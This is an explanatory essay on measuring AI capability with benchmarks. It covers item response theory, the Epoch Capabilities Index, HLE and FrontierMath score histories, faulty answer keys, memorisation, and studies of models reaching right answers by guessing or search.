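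*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues against using a question's failure rate as its difficulty, because the rate also depends on which models tried the question. Suppose models with an ability of 0 solve one question half the time, and models with an ability of 2 solve another question half the time. Both questions have a failure rate of 50%, but their difficulties are 0 and 2. With a slope of 1, the weaker models would solve the harder question only 12% of the time. To compare the two groups, researchers need some overlap, such as a few models that tried both questions.

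Once researchers have estimated the models' abilities, they can add a new question without re-estimating everything. Suppose models with abilities of 0 and 2 each try a question ten times, and solve it two and seven times respectively. If all slopes are 1, the best estimate of the question's difficulty is the value at which we would expect nine successes in total. We would expect ten at a difficulty of 1 and about nine at 1.25, so the estimate is about 1.25.

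This makes difficulty less dependent on which models existed when a benchmark came out. Adding a much stronger model to the table doesn't have to change the estimated difficulties, because the formula already predicts that a high-ability model will solve most questions.

Screening can still bias the estimates, even if researchers collect fresh answers, because the screening models may find the surviving questions unusually hard.

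### Why steady improvement looks sudden

The formula can be rearranged as

a(θ − b) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction on the right is the odds of success, so a given step in ability always multiplies the odds by the same factor. If a model's chance of success rises from 3% to 13%, its odds rise from 0.031 (3 to 97) to 0.149, which is 4.8 times as high. A model that starts at 40% has odds of 0.667, and multiplying those by 4.8 gives 3.2, or about 76%. The same step in ability raises the first model's chance of success by 10 percentage points and the second's by 36.

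If a series of models improves by this step every six months, its scores will look like this:

| Time | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3% | |
| 6 months | 13% | 10 points |
| 12 months | 42% | 29 points |
| 18 months | 78% | 36 points |
| 24 months | 94% | 17 points |
| 30 months | 99% | 4 points |

Someone who saw only the scores might report a slow start, a breakthrough and then a slowdown, even though ability rose at a constant rate.

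Results near the bottom of the curve also provide little information about ability. For a given slope, the information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of solving the question. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.03 when p is 3%, so we would need nearly nine times as many questions at 3% to measure a model's ability as precisely as at 50%.

The score on a whole benchmark is an average of many such curves. The benchmark's curve is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, and flatter if their difficulties vary widely, because models pass the easy questions long before the hard ones. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, a narrow range of difficulties makes a benchmark sensitive to small differences, but only among models near that level. A wide range keeps it useful for longer, but makes its results noisier because there are few questions at each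 level.

### The Rosetta Stone paper and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. They used average scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Their data consisted of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fills about a fifth of the possible table. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

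Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions the same. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a commonsense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o had 1.77 and GPT-5, at high effort, had 2.65.

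FrontierMath's Tier 4 was among the hardest benchmarks in the data, which didn't include HLE. The estimated difficulties of the hardest benchmarks were well above the capability of any model at the time, but Ho and colleagues think these estimates are probably too high. Few models score well on new benchmarks, so most of the data comes from the flat bottom of the curve, where different combinations of difficulty and slope fit equally well. A score of 2% could mean that a model is 3.9 units below a benchmark with a slope of 1, or only one unit below a benchmark with a slope of 4. In the second case, later models would need only a quarter as much improvement to reach 50%. Even with this method, near-zero scores at release are therefore poor evidence of how far models are from succeeding.

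Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists the 41 benchmarks the index is based on. Anthropic has used its own version, with both internal and public benchmarks, to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method.

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability and difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for each benchmark's scale, so a model can't qualify on scores near zero alone. *Methodology* also shows that benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles,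 both have a difficulty of about 145, but going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

The S-shape is visible in real scores from Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, which used an earlier version of the index. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME is a set of practice problems for the AIME contest.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
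|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 117 | 70% | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini (medium) | 135 | | 45% | 2% |
| o3-mini (high) | 140 | | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | | 87% | 25% |

From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3-mini, a gain of about ten ECI points, the contest score rises by 70 percentage points and the FrontierMath score by 10. Over the next ten ECI points, the contest score rises by 10 percentage points and the FrontierMath score by 14. The two benchmarks therefore give quite different impressions of when models improved.

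### HLE question by question

Whole-benchmark scores can't show which questions are hard. Stanford AIMS Lab's table of HLE results gives a rough indication through the share of models that solved each question, but that share isn't yet an estimate of the question's difficulty.

Three of the six questions shown have a solve rate of 0%, and the other three have rates of 44%, 78% and 100%. One that most models solved is about *The Tale of Genji*, an eleventh-century Japanese novel whose chapters correspond to patterns in a traditional incense game. The solver has to give the pattern for chapter 39. The question with a 44% solve rate requires working out which of six actors appeared together in television series between 2017 and 2022. One that no model solved requires identifying three chemical products.

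HLE's release scores couldn't show such differences, because a question just out of reach and a much harder one both counted as failures.

The solve rates are rough because each question has results from only about seven of the 19 models, and different models tried different questions. Two models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, average exactly 0%, perhaps because they have very few results. On one of the unsolved questions, the correct answer is a list of pairs of letters, but the answer recorded for Gemini 3 Pro is "15.3", which looks more like a mix-up in the data than a failed attempt.

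Item response theory can correct for stronger models trying some questions and weaker models trying others, but it can't make up for having so few results. Suppose nine models try a question with a slope of 1, and each has about a 50% chance of solving it. The standard error of the estimated difficulty is 1/√(9 × 0.25), or 0.67 units, even if we know the models' abilities exactly. Two standard errors in either direction is 1.3 units, nearly as much as the step that lifts a score from 3% to 13%. With 1,000 students, the standard error would be 0.06.

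*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about estimates from tens or hundreds of models. As a partial remedy, it proposes using the probability a model gives to the correct option, which distinguishes a model that nearly chose the right answer from one that gave it almost no chance. This is possible only for multiple-choice questions, and only if the developer lets researchers see the probabilities.

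Sun and colleagues ran each of 12 models up to 32 times per question on most of the 25 benchmarks they analysed. Their estimates stayed stable when they left out one model at a time. Repeated runs measure those models more accurately, but they don't show how a different kind of model would do.

Sun and colleagues also looked for gaps in difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, the five largest gaps between neighbouring questions cover 26% of the range from easiest to hardest. On the 30-question AIME contests from 2024 and 2025, the five largest cover about half. They warn that a model's score could stay the same when the model improves at a level where the benchmark has no questions. However, under the formula they used to estimate difficulty, a more able model does better on questions at every level, so the warning applies only if real improvements don't follow the formula.

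### Defining difficulty by who should pass

HLE's screening required models to fail a question, which set a lower limit on difficulty but no upper limit, so an impossible question would have passed. *ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) sets both limits by using two models, called solvers. A question has the right difficulty if exactly one of them can solve it.

They use this to test how well models write mathematics questions. In each session, the model being tested (the writer) tries out four questions on two solvers, sees summaries of their answers and then writes a final question. Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that question three times, and if it gives the same answer each time, that answer becomes the answer key. The writer succeeds if exactly one of the two solvers matches the key. Twenty solvers make 190 pairs, and each writer has ten sessions with every pair.

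The best of five writers succeeded 44.9% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also took part as a writer, did best when one solver was small and the other large, and worst when both were large. This makes sense because, with two large solvers, it had to write harder questions that fell within a narrow range of difficulty.

Pratt and colleagues argue that placing a question this precisely requires understanding how to solve it. But a success doesn't always mean that the question falls between the two solvers' abilities, because each solver answers the final question only once and the writer succeeds whichever one gets it right. If two equally good solvers each have a 50% chance of answering correctly, exactly one will do so half the time. A writer that always produced such questions would score 50%, more than the current record, without finding any difference between the solvers.

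If the solvers' chances of success are 73% and 27%, exactly one succeeds 61% of the time, and the weaker solver is the one that succeeds in about one in eight of those cases. Running each solver several times on the final question would show how often a success reflects a real difference between the solvers. The answer key could also be wrong if Gemini makes the same mistake three times.

### Unsolved questions and wrong keys

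If every model fails a question, its difficulty has no best estimate. A difficulty of 5 fits the failures better than 4, 10 fits them better than 5, and so on without limit. Bayesian methods give a finite answer, but it depends heavily on what the researchers assumed about difficulties before they saw the data. Many of HLE's questions were in this position at release, and they are the questions whose difficulty people most want to know.

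A question with a wrong answer key produces the same pattern of failures as a very hard one. One of the unsolved questions in the Stanford table asks which piece of statistical code matches the way some data was generated. Grok 4 flagged a possible transcription error in the question's code. The models' failures are consistent with either a faulty question or a sound but very hard one.

When some models do match the answer key, the slope of a question's curve can help identify faulty questions. Strong models should succeed more often than weak ones, so a question with a flat curve is worth checking. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) estimated difficulties and slopes for HLE's multiple-choice questions and found that extremely difficult ones tended to have lower slopes. Wrong keys would produce this pattern, but so would models answering mostly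 by guessing.

Errors also distort the estimated difficulty of a whole benchmark. If models got no credit for the FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed, a model that could solve half of the benchmark would have scored 29%. With a slope of 1, the formula would place that model's ability 0.9 units below the benchmark's difficulty, when the two should be equal. The formula also allows scores up to 100%, so when better models levelled off below that, the faulty problems would look extremely hard.

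*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, proposes giving each benchmark a ceiling for this reason. Researchers would still need to audit the benchmark to know where to set the ceiling, unless scores on it have already levelled off.

### One ability or several

The simplest version of the theory gives each model a single ability. It also assumes that, once we know this ability, a model's success on one question doesn't help predict its success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends the theory for AI benchmarks but notes that this second assumption can be a problem for some. For example, ten questions about the same theorem provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

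Some evidence supports using one number. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how models rank on 17 benchmarks and finds a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation is 0.79 within a category such as mathematics and 0.68 between categories. Part of this agreement probably comes from comparing old models with new ones, which tend to be better at everything.

Models with the same ECI can score very differently on a single benchmark. In the data behind *Interpreting ECI*, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, run without extended reasoning, both have an ECI of 138, but Grok 3 scored 56% on the practice contest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36%. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves recognising places in images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

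One scale works even less well when it has to include people. Most people solve nearly all of ARC-AGI's puzzles but score near chance on GPQA, and many models do the reverse. The *Four-Axis* analysis therefore gives each test-taker four abilities, labeled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. FrontierMath depends mainly on the scientific ability and the Remote Labor Index on the agentic one. The four abilities together predicted held-out scores much better than a single ability did.

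It also needed stronger assumptions, because only 6% of its table of scores was filled. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a series is probably better than the last. Even then, four of their ten runs placed people differently relative to models.

### Are equal steps really equal?

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on its index should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay, objects that the assumed curve, not the data, determines the size of each step. If every benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, we could rank the models by their scores but not tell how far apart they are.

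Ho and colleagues' own checks support this objection. They also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it explained 87% of the variation in scores, compared with 86% for the S-shaped curve. With the straight line, the step that lifts a score from 3% to 13% would lift one from 40% to 50%, rather than to the 76% implied by the S-shaped curve. Scores flatten at the ends in both versions, but the amount of progress that a rise in the middle represents depends on which one is used.

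The essay also objects that benchmark makers choose questions to suit current models, for example by screening, so a change in the trend may come from the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' rate of improvement nearly doubled from about April 2024. METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration, but the essay suggests that both accelerations could come from the same measurement flaw. Ho and colleagues also tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time.

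## Interpreting scores as models improve

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath's Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, AI systems had solved every problem in the tier at least once, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. Epoch AI had warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

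Most of that rise came from better models, but Epoch AI also corrected the answer keys during those months, and different testers ran the models under different settings.

### Scores from release to late 2026

| Benchmark and version | Date | Model | Score | Tester and settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | The benchmark's makers |
| GPQA Diamond | Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |
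| HLE | January 2025 | o3-mini | 13.4% | Phan and colleagues; high effort, text-only questions |
| HLE | January 2026 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | HLE's organisers, in *Nature* |
| HLE | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | Artificial Analysis; maximum effort |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, original | November 2024 | Best model tested | Under 2% | Epoch AI; preliminary software |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, original | December 2024 | o3 | 25% | OpenAI; large computing budget |
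| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, original | October 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | Epoch AI; single run |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, original | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | Epoch AI; single run |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original | July 2025 | Best model listed | About 5% | 量子位, from the leaderboard |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Epoch AI; three technical failures marked wrong |
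| FrontierMath Tier 4, original | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Epoch AI; single run |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | By September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | 量子位; tester not named |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | Epoch AI |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
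| Remote Labor Index | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic; high effort |

The corrected Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so each one is worth 2.4 percentage points. Claude Fable 5 solved 37 of them, or 90.2%, and would have scored 87.8% with one fewer. GPT-6 Astra solved 40, or 97.6%.

"Solved at least once" counts successes by any model on any run, so every Tier 4 problem could be solved at least once before any single model scored 100%. In March 2026, Epoch AI put the share of Tier 4 problems solved at least once at 42%, when the best single run had solved 38%. GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in September.

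### Did a lower release score buy more time?

Benchmark makers want low scores at release partly so that their benchmarks will last. The odds of success are useful for comparing how long benchmarks last, because on an S-shaped curve an equal gain in ability always multiplies the odds by the same factor. The best score on HLE rose from 13.4% to 74.3% in 22 months, which raised the odds from 0.15 to 2.9, or about four doublings.

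| Benchmark | First and latest score | Months between them | Average time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 13.4% to 74.3% | 22 | 5.2 months |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 2% to 50% | 16 | 2.8 months |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 41.3% | 13 | 2.7 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% to 97.6% | 14 | 1.5 months |

HLE had the highest first score of the four benchmarks, and its scores have risen the most slowly. Tier 4 started at about 5% and could no longer separate the best models after little more than a year. Four benchmarks with different testers can't establish a general rule, but these results don't support the idea that a benchmark with a lower score at release stays useful for longer.

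All else being equal, a benchmark lasts longer if scores start lower. Raising a score from 2% to 13.4% takes about three doublings of the odds, which would add 15 months to a benchmark's life at HLE's pace but only four months at Tier 4's. How quickly scores climb therefore matters more than where they start, and the release score gives no information about how fast they will climb.

HLE scores may have risen slowly for two reasons that have little to do with how low they were at release. Its questions cover over a hundred subjects and vary greatly in difficulty, so models start getting them right a few at a time. Its faulty answer keys also hold scores down. If Claude Fable 5.2 got 20% on the roughly 26% of questions that Zhai and colleagues repaired, as the best earlier models did before the repairs, it would need to get about 93% of the others right to score 74.3%. If instead 15.4% of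 the answers are disputed, as the organisers estimate, and it got no credit for those questions, it would need to get 88% of the rest right.

So if Artificial Analysis used the original answer keys, HLE may be much closer to saturation than it appears from the 74.3% score. A score in the high eighties would then be suspicious, because a model could hardly reach it without repeating some of the mistakes in those keys.

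### Forecasts and outcomes

Phan and colleagues called it plausible that models would pass 50% on HLE by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that November, scored 40% on the text-only questions, or 48% when graded with the repaired answer keys. A system with search tools or several attempts might have done better, and "plausible" is too vague to mark as right or wrong. Still, the remark was a much better guide to models' progress in 2025 than the low scores in the same paper.

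Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, in which 421 people gave numerical forecasts.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
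| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact. The forecasters were mostly followers of the AI Digest, and half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, so they were probably more likely than most people to predict fast progress. But those who expected machines to reach that level by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later.

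Knowing how hard FrontierMath's problems were for people turned out to be less useful for predicting AI scores than knowing how quickly scores on earlier benchmarks had risen. Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 cracked a 20-year math problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to stay beyond AI for years, and that another mathematician, Igor Pak, thought some might take as long as 50 years.

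Errors in answer keys can also make forecasts unreliable. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026* drew 293 forecasters and resolved to "No". One reason listed against success was an error rate of "probably 10%". The error rate turned out to be 42%, which could have limited scores to as low as 58% and made 85% impossible.

Something similar happened on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. In February 2026, traders in the market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* put the chance of a score of 80% or more by the end of the year at 13%. In May, shortly before the corrected version came out, they put it at 16%. A model passed 80% within months.

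The traders had thought a score of 60–70% most likely. If the 19 faulty private problems could earn no credit, a perfect solver would have scored 60% on the original version. The traders may have judged the models fairly well and been wrong mainly about the benchmark, although under the market's rules an updated version of comparable difficulty would count. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 forecast in its *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September*, perhaps because of the same change.

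### Memorised answers

A model can score higher on a public benchmark because its training data included the answers. Suppose it has memorised a share c of the answers and would solve a share s of the remaining questions. Its score is then

public score = c + (1 − c)s

On a private set of equal difficulty it would score s, so the two scores together give an estimate of how much it has memorised:

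c = (public score − private score) / (1 − private score)

FrontierMath comes closest to allowing this comparison. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on those Epoch AI held out, which gives a c of 17%. But the ten-point gap has a standard error of 7.5 points, so the results are also consistent with no memorisation.

On Tier 4, the gap is reversed, with higher scores on the held-out problems, which may be easier. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 Pro also did better on the held-out problems. In two runs, it solved five of the 20 held out and three of the 28 that OpenAI had.

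HLE needs such a check more, because its 2,500 questions and answers have been public since early 2025. Phan and colleagues kept a private set for this purpose, but their paper doesn't compare scores on the two sets. For a model scoring around 70%, a private set of about 400 questions would be enough to detect a five-point gap. Until somebody publishes this comparison for current models, we can't tell how much of Claude Fable 5.2's 74.3% comes from recalling the published answers.

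Memorising an answer is also only the extreme case of contamination, which Adamczewski and Bloom, following Tao, describe as a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from the literature. Towards the other end, it combines known results and techniques, as mathematicians do all the time, and the word "contamination" hardly fits.

### Search tools

A model with a search tool can find published work that makes a problem easier than intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggested that it had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

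Finding it was useful research and broke no rules. But the author had designed the problem to require certain mathematics, and the model got credit without doing most of that mathematics. The success is good evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro can use the literature, but weaker evidence that it could have solved the problem alone.

A model with unrestricted search can find HLE's answer key, so its score may measure little more than whether it did. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more careful test, in which models get an offline collection of papers and no internet access while they try to settle 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. None of the problems had a known solution in August 2026, so a model trained before then can't have memorised one. As solutions appear, Epoch AI can compare newer models on only the problems that were still open when their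 training data ended.

### Training aimed at the benchmark

Developers can also train a model on questions similar to a benchmark's without using the benchmark itself. In its review of the forecasts, Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often leads its model announcements with the SWE-Bench Verified score, and that some people's job is to raise that score. Several forecasters expected fast progress for this reason, but the score ended the year seven points below the median forecast.

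It is hard to measure how much such training raises scores. Comparing public scores with scores on a private set from the same makers won't reveal the effect, because practice on similar questions raises both. The training may also teach the model something useful, just as practising thousands of integrals makes a person better at integration as well as at integration exams. Finding out whether the improvement carries over to tests with a different format requires more than one benchmark.

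### Larger budgets and corrected keys

The effect of a larger budget is easier to measure, because testers can run the same model at different budgets. On HLE, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 66.2%, 68.9% and 74.3% for its three highest effort levels.

The Erdős problems show the effect on harder work. With one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, at a total cost of about $20,000. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets, which raised the number settled to five. All attempts together cost over $220,000. The successful attempts at the three extra problems each cost at least $363, so repeating the $300 attempts would probably not have solved those problems. Another 172 attempts at other problems failed.

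Correcting the answer keys can have an even larger effect. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the original 48 private problems in Tier 4, or 38%. If it got no credit on the 19 faulty problems, it solved 18 of the 29 sound ones, or 62%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, about 60 points above GPT-5.4 Pro's original score. About 25 of those points would then come from repairing the benchmark and 35 from the better model and its settings.

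### Right answers by the wrong method

Phan and colleagues said that a high HLE score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions and knowledge of current science. They said it would not by itself suggest that a model could do research autonomously or was an "artificial general intelligence", because HLE consists of structured academic problems.

Even the first part assumes that a model that gives an expert's answer has reasoned somewhat like an expert. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* with eleven models on competition problems and HLE questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for solutions that reached the right answer by guessing, searching through candidates or recalling a formula when the question was meant to test a derivation.

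A panel of three AI models checked 3,528 solutions for these shortcuts, voting on each one without seeing the answer key. Researchers tuned the panel's instructions on solutions labelled by specialists with PhDs. The share of a model's correct answers that the panel flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy without flagged solutions |
|---|---|---|
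| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on accuracy but third among these five models when the flagged solutions are excluded. GPT-4.1 loses nearly half of its score, so shortcuts can inflate low scores as well as high ones.

Of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, the panel flagged 2.2% on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on HLE. For the strongest current version of each model, the HLE figure was 26.3%. Answer format seems to matter too. The panel flagged only 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, perhaps because its answers are formulas, which are harder to find by trial and error than whole numbers.

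Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that specialists had found and wrongly flagged only 17% of the sound solutions. With those error rates, however, the panel would undercount shortcuts only if they made up more than about 30% of solutions. Shortcuts made up 35% of the labelled sample, which the researchers had deliberately stocked with suspicious solutions. If only 10 solutions in 100 were shortcuts, the panel would miss about four and wrongly flag fifteen. The panel must wrongly flag a smaller share of sound solutions on some material, since it flagged so few of the easy problems, but the rates for the strongest models could be too high as easily as too low.

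People can also disagree about what counts as a shortcut. One question asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near it until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the search replaced the number theory the question was meant to test. Yet a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves that the answer is right. A mathematician might well give the solution full marks and fault the question for allowing this method.

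In a clearer case, one model wrote that it would "bet on a small solution I missed", then proposed an answer and checked it. A correct answer found this way is poor evidence that the model could solve the next problem.

Ren and colleagues also told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and to give up if they couldn't find a rigorous solution. With the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. Accuracy fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, when solutions the panel had flagged were not counted as correct. The researchers conclude that most of the lost points came from solutions that used shortcuts. But by their figures, about two fifths of the loss came from solutions the panel had considered sound, so the instructions also discouraged some good work.

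FrontierMath has examples of both kinds of success. According to 量子位, models had solved three Tier 4 problems by the time the tier launched, each time relying on correct assumptions they hadn't justified. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, contributed the last problem to be solved. He said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, but that GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

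### One model on five tests

GPT-6 Astra's results elsewhere help show what its high scores support.

| Test | What counts as success | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | The right final answer | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | The right option out of four | 96.3% |
| First Proof, October 2026 | A proof that experts accept as correct | 7 of 10 |
| Remote Labor Index | Work that a client would accept | About 21% |
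| FrontierMath Erdős | A computer-checked solution to an open problem | 2 of 68 |

The tests also differ in difficulty and budget, so the table can't show how much harder it is to write a proof than to find an answer. It does show that the first two results are a poor guide to the other three.

First Proof used research problems with known solutions of at most twelve pages. Thirty experts graded the results and found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. A tester who checked only the final answers would miss the inadequate citations, but a mathematician would have to fix them before publishing the work.

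The last row probably understates the model's mathematical ability, because the model also had to write its solutions in Lean. Epoch AI cites an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines to formalise. The result applies only to a single attempt at $300 per problem.

A benchmark score also doesn't translate directly into economic value. The forecasters who were nearly right about FrontierMath still greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but according to Epoch AI, it reached $30.4 billion.

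### Easy questions, every time

A model that scores high on expert questions may still get easy ones wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested this with 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

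The prompts come in families of four closely related versions, and models answered them repeatedly. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, and given four attempts they could solve every family. But when Kelly and colleagues required success across all repeated attempts and related versions, the average fell to 85.8%. The least reliable of the 18 models had a gap of 80 points between what it could do at least once and what it did consistently.

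Some drop in score is unavoidable when a model must be right several times in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61%. The 97% is the relevant figure for someone who asks a single question and checks the answer, but consistency matters more for a company that runs thousands of orders through a model unattended.

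Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. The low consistency may therefore be weak evidence about a model that only reads contracts.

Kelly and colleagues also selected prompts partly by model failure, keeping an initial prompt only if at least one of five screening models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. So, like HLE's release scores, the results overstate how often models fail on such tasks in general. A random sample of easy questions would give a better estimate of everyday reliability but would need many more questions to find the failures.

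## Revising or replacing a benchmark that has become too easy

GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3%, each with a standard error of about 1.4 points. The gap between them is smaller than that error, so the benchmark can no longer show which model is better. It is saturated for leading models, though it may still be useful for testing small, cheap ones.

An overall score isn't enough to tell whether a benchmark is saturated, whether the score is high or moderate. Faulty answer keys can put the highest achievable score well below 100%, so it helps to check individual questions too. If the leading models all solve a question every time, it no longer separates them. If specialists find that most of the questions models still fail have wrong answer keys, there is little room left for improvement. The physics benchmark CritPt was partly saturated when its second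 version came out. Seven leading models all solved the same 30 of its 70 questions in all five attempts, so those questions added 43 points to each model's score.

Benchmark makers can sometimes get more use out of a benchmark by correcting its answer key, as Epoch AI did for FrontierMath. They can also set tasks that take people longer, or require a model to succeed every time. Otherwise they have to change the questions.

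### Keeping the harder or cleaner questions

The cheapest way to change a benchmark is to select from the questions it already has. Artificial Analysis (2026) did this in October 2026, when it revised its Intelligence Index, an average of nine benchmarks. It replaced three of the older benchmarks with new versions:

| New version | What changed | Questions | Private? | Best score at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
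| HLE-Diamond | A refined selection from HLE, half reasoning and half knowledge | 1,000 | No | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Authors revised the questions; the 30 always-solved ones are gone | 40 | Yes | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Saturated and public questions removed, new ones added, faulty ones revised | 3,000 | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 on the benchmark's own index |

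On CritPt's hard subset, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models solve all 30 questions left out of the subset, they would score about 84% and 78% on the full set. The same difference of four or five questions is an 11-point gap on the subset and a 6-point gap on the full set. The standard error grows by the same factor as the gap, so removing the easy questions makes the difference look larger but no more certain. Removing them does save money, since a test with five attempts per question needs 200 answers instead of 350.

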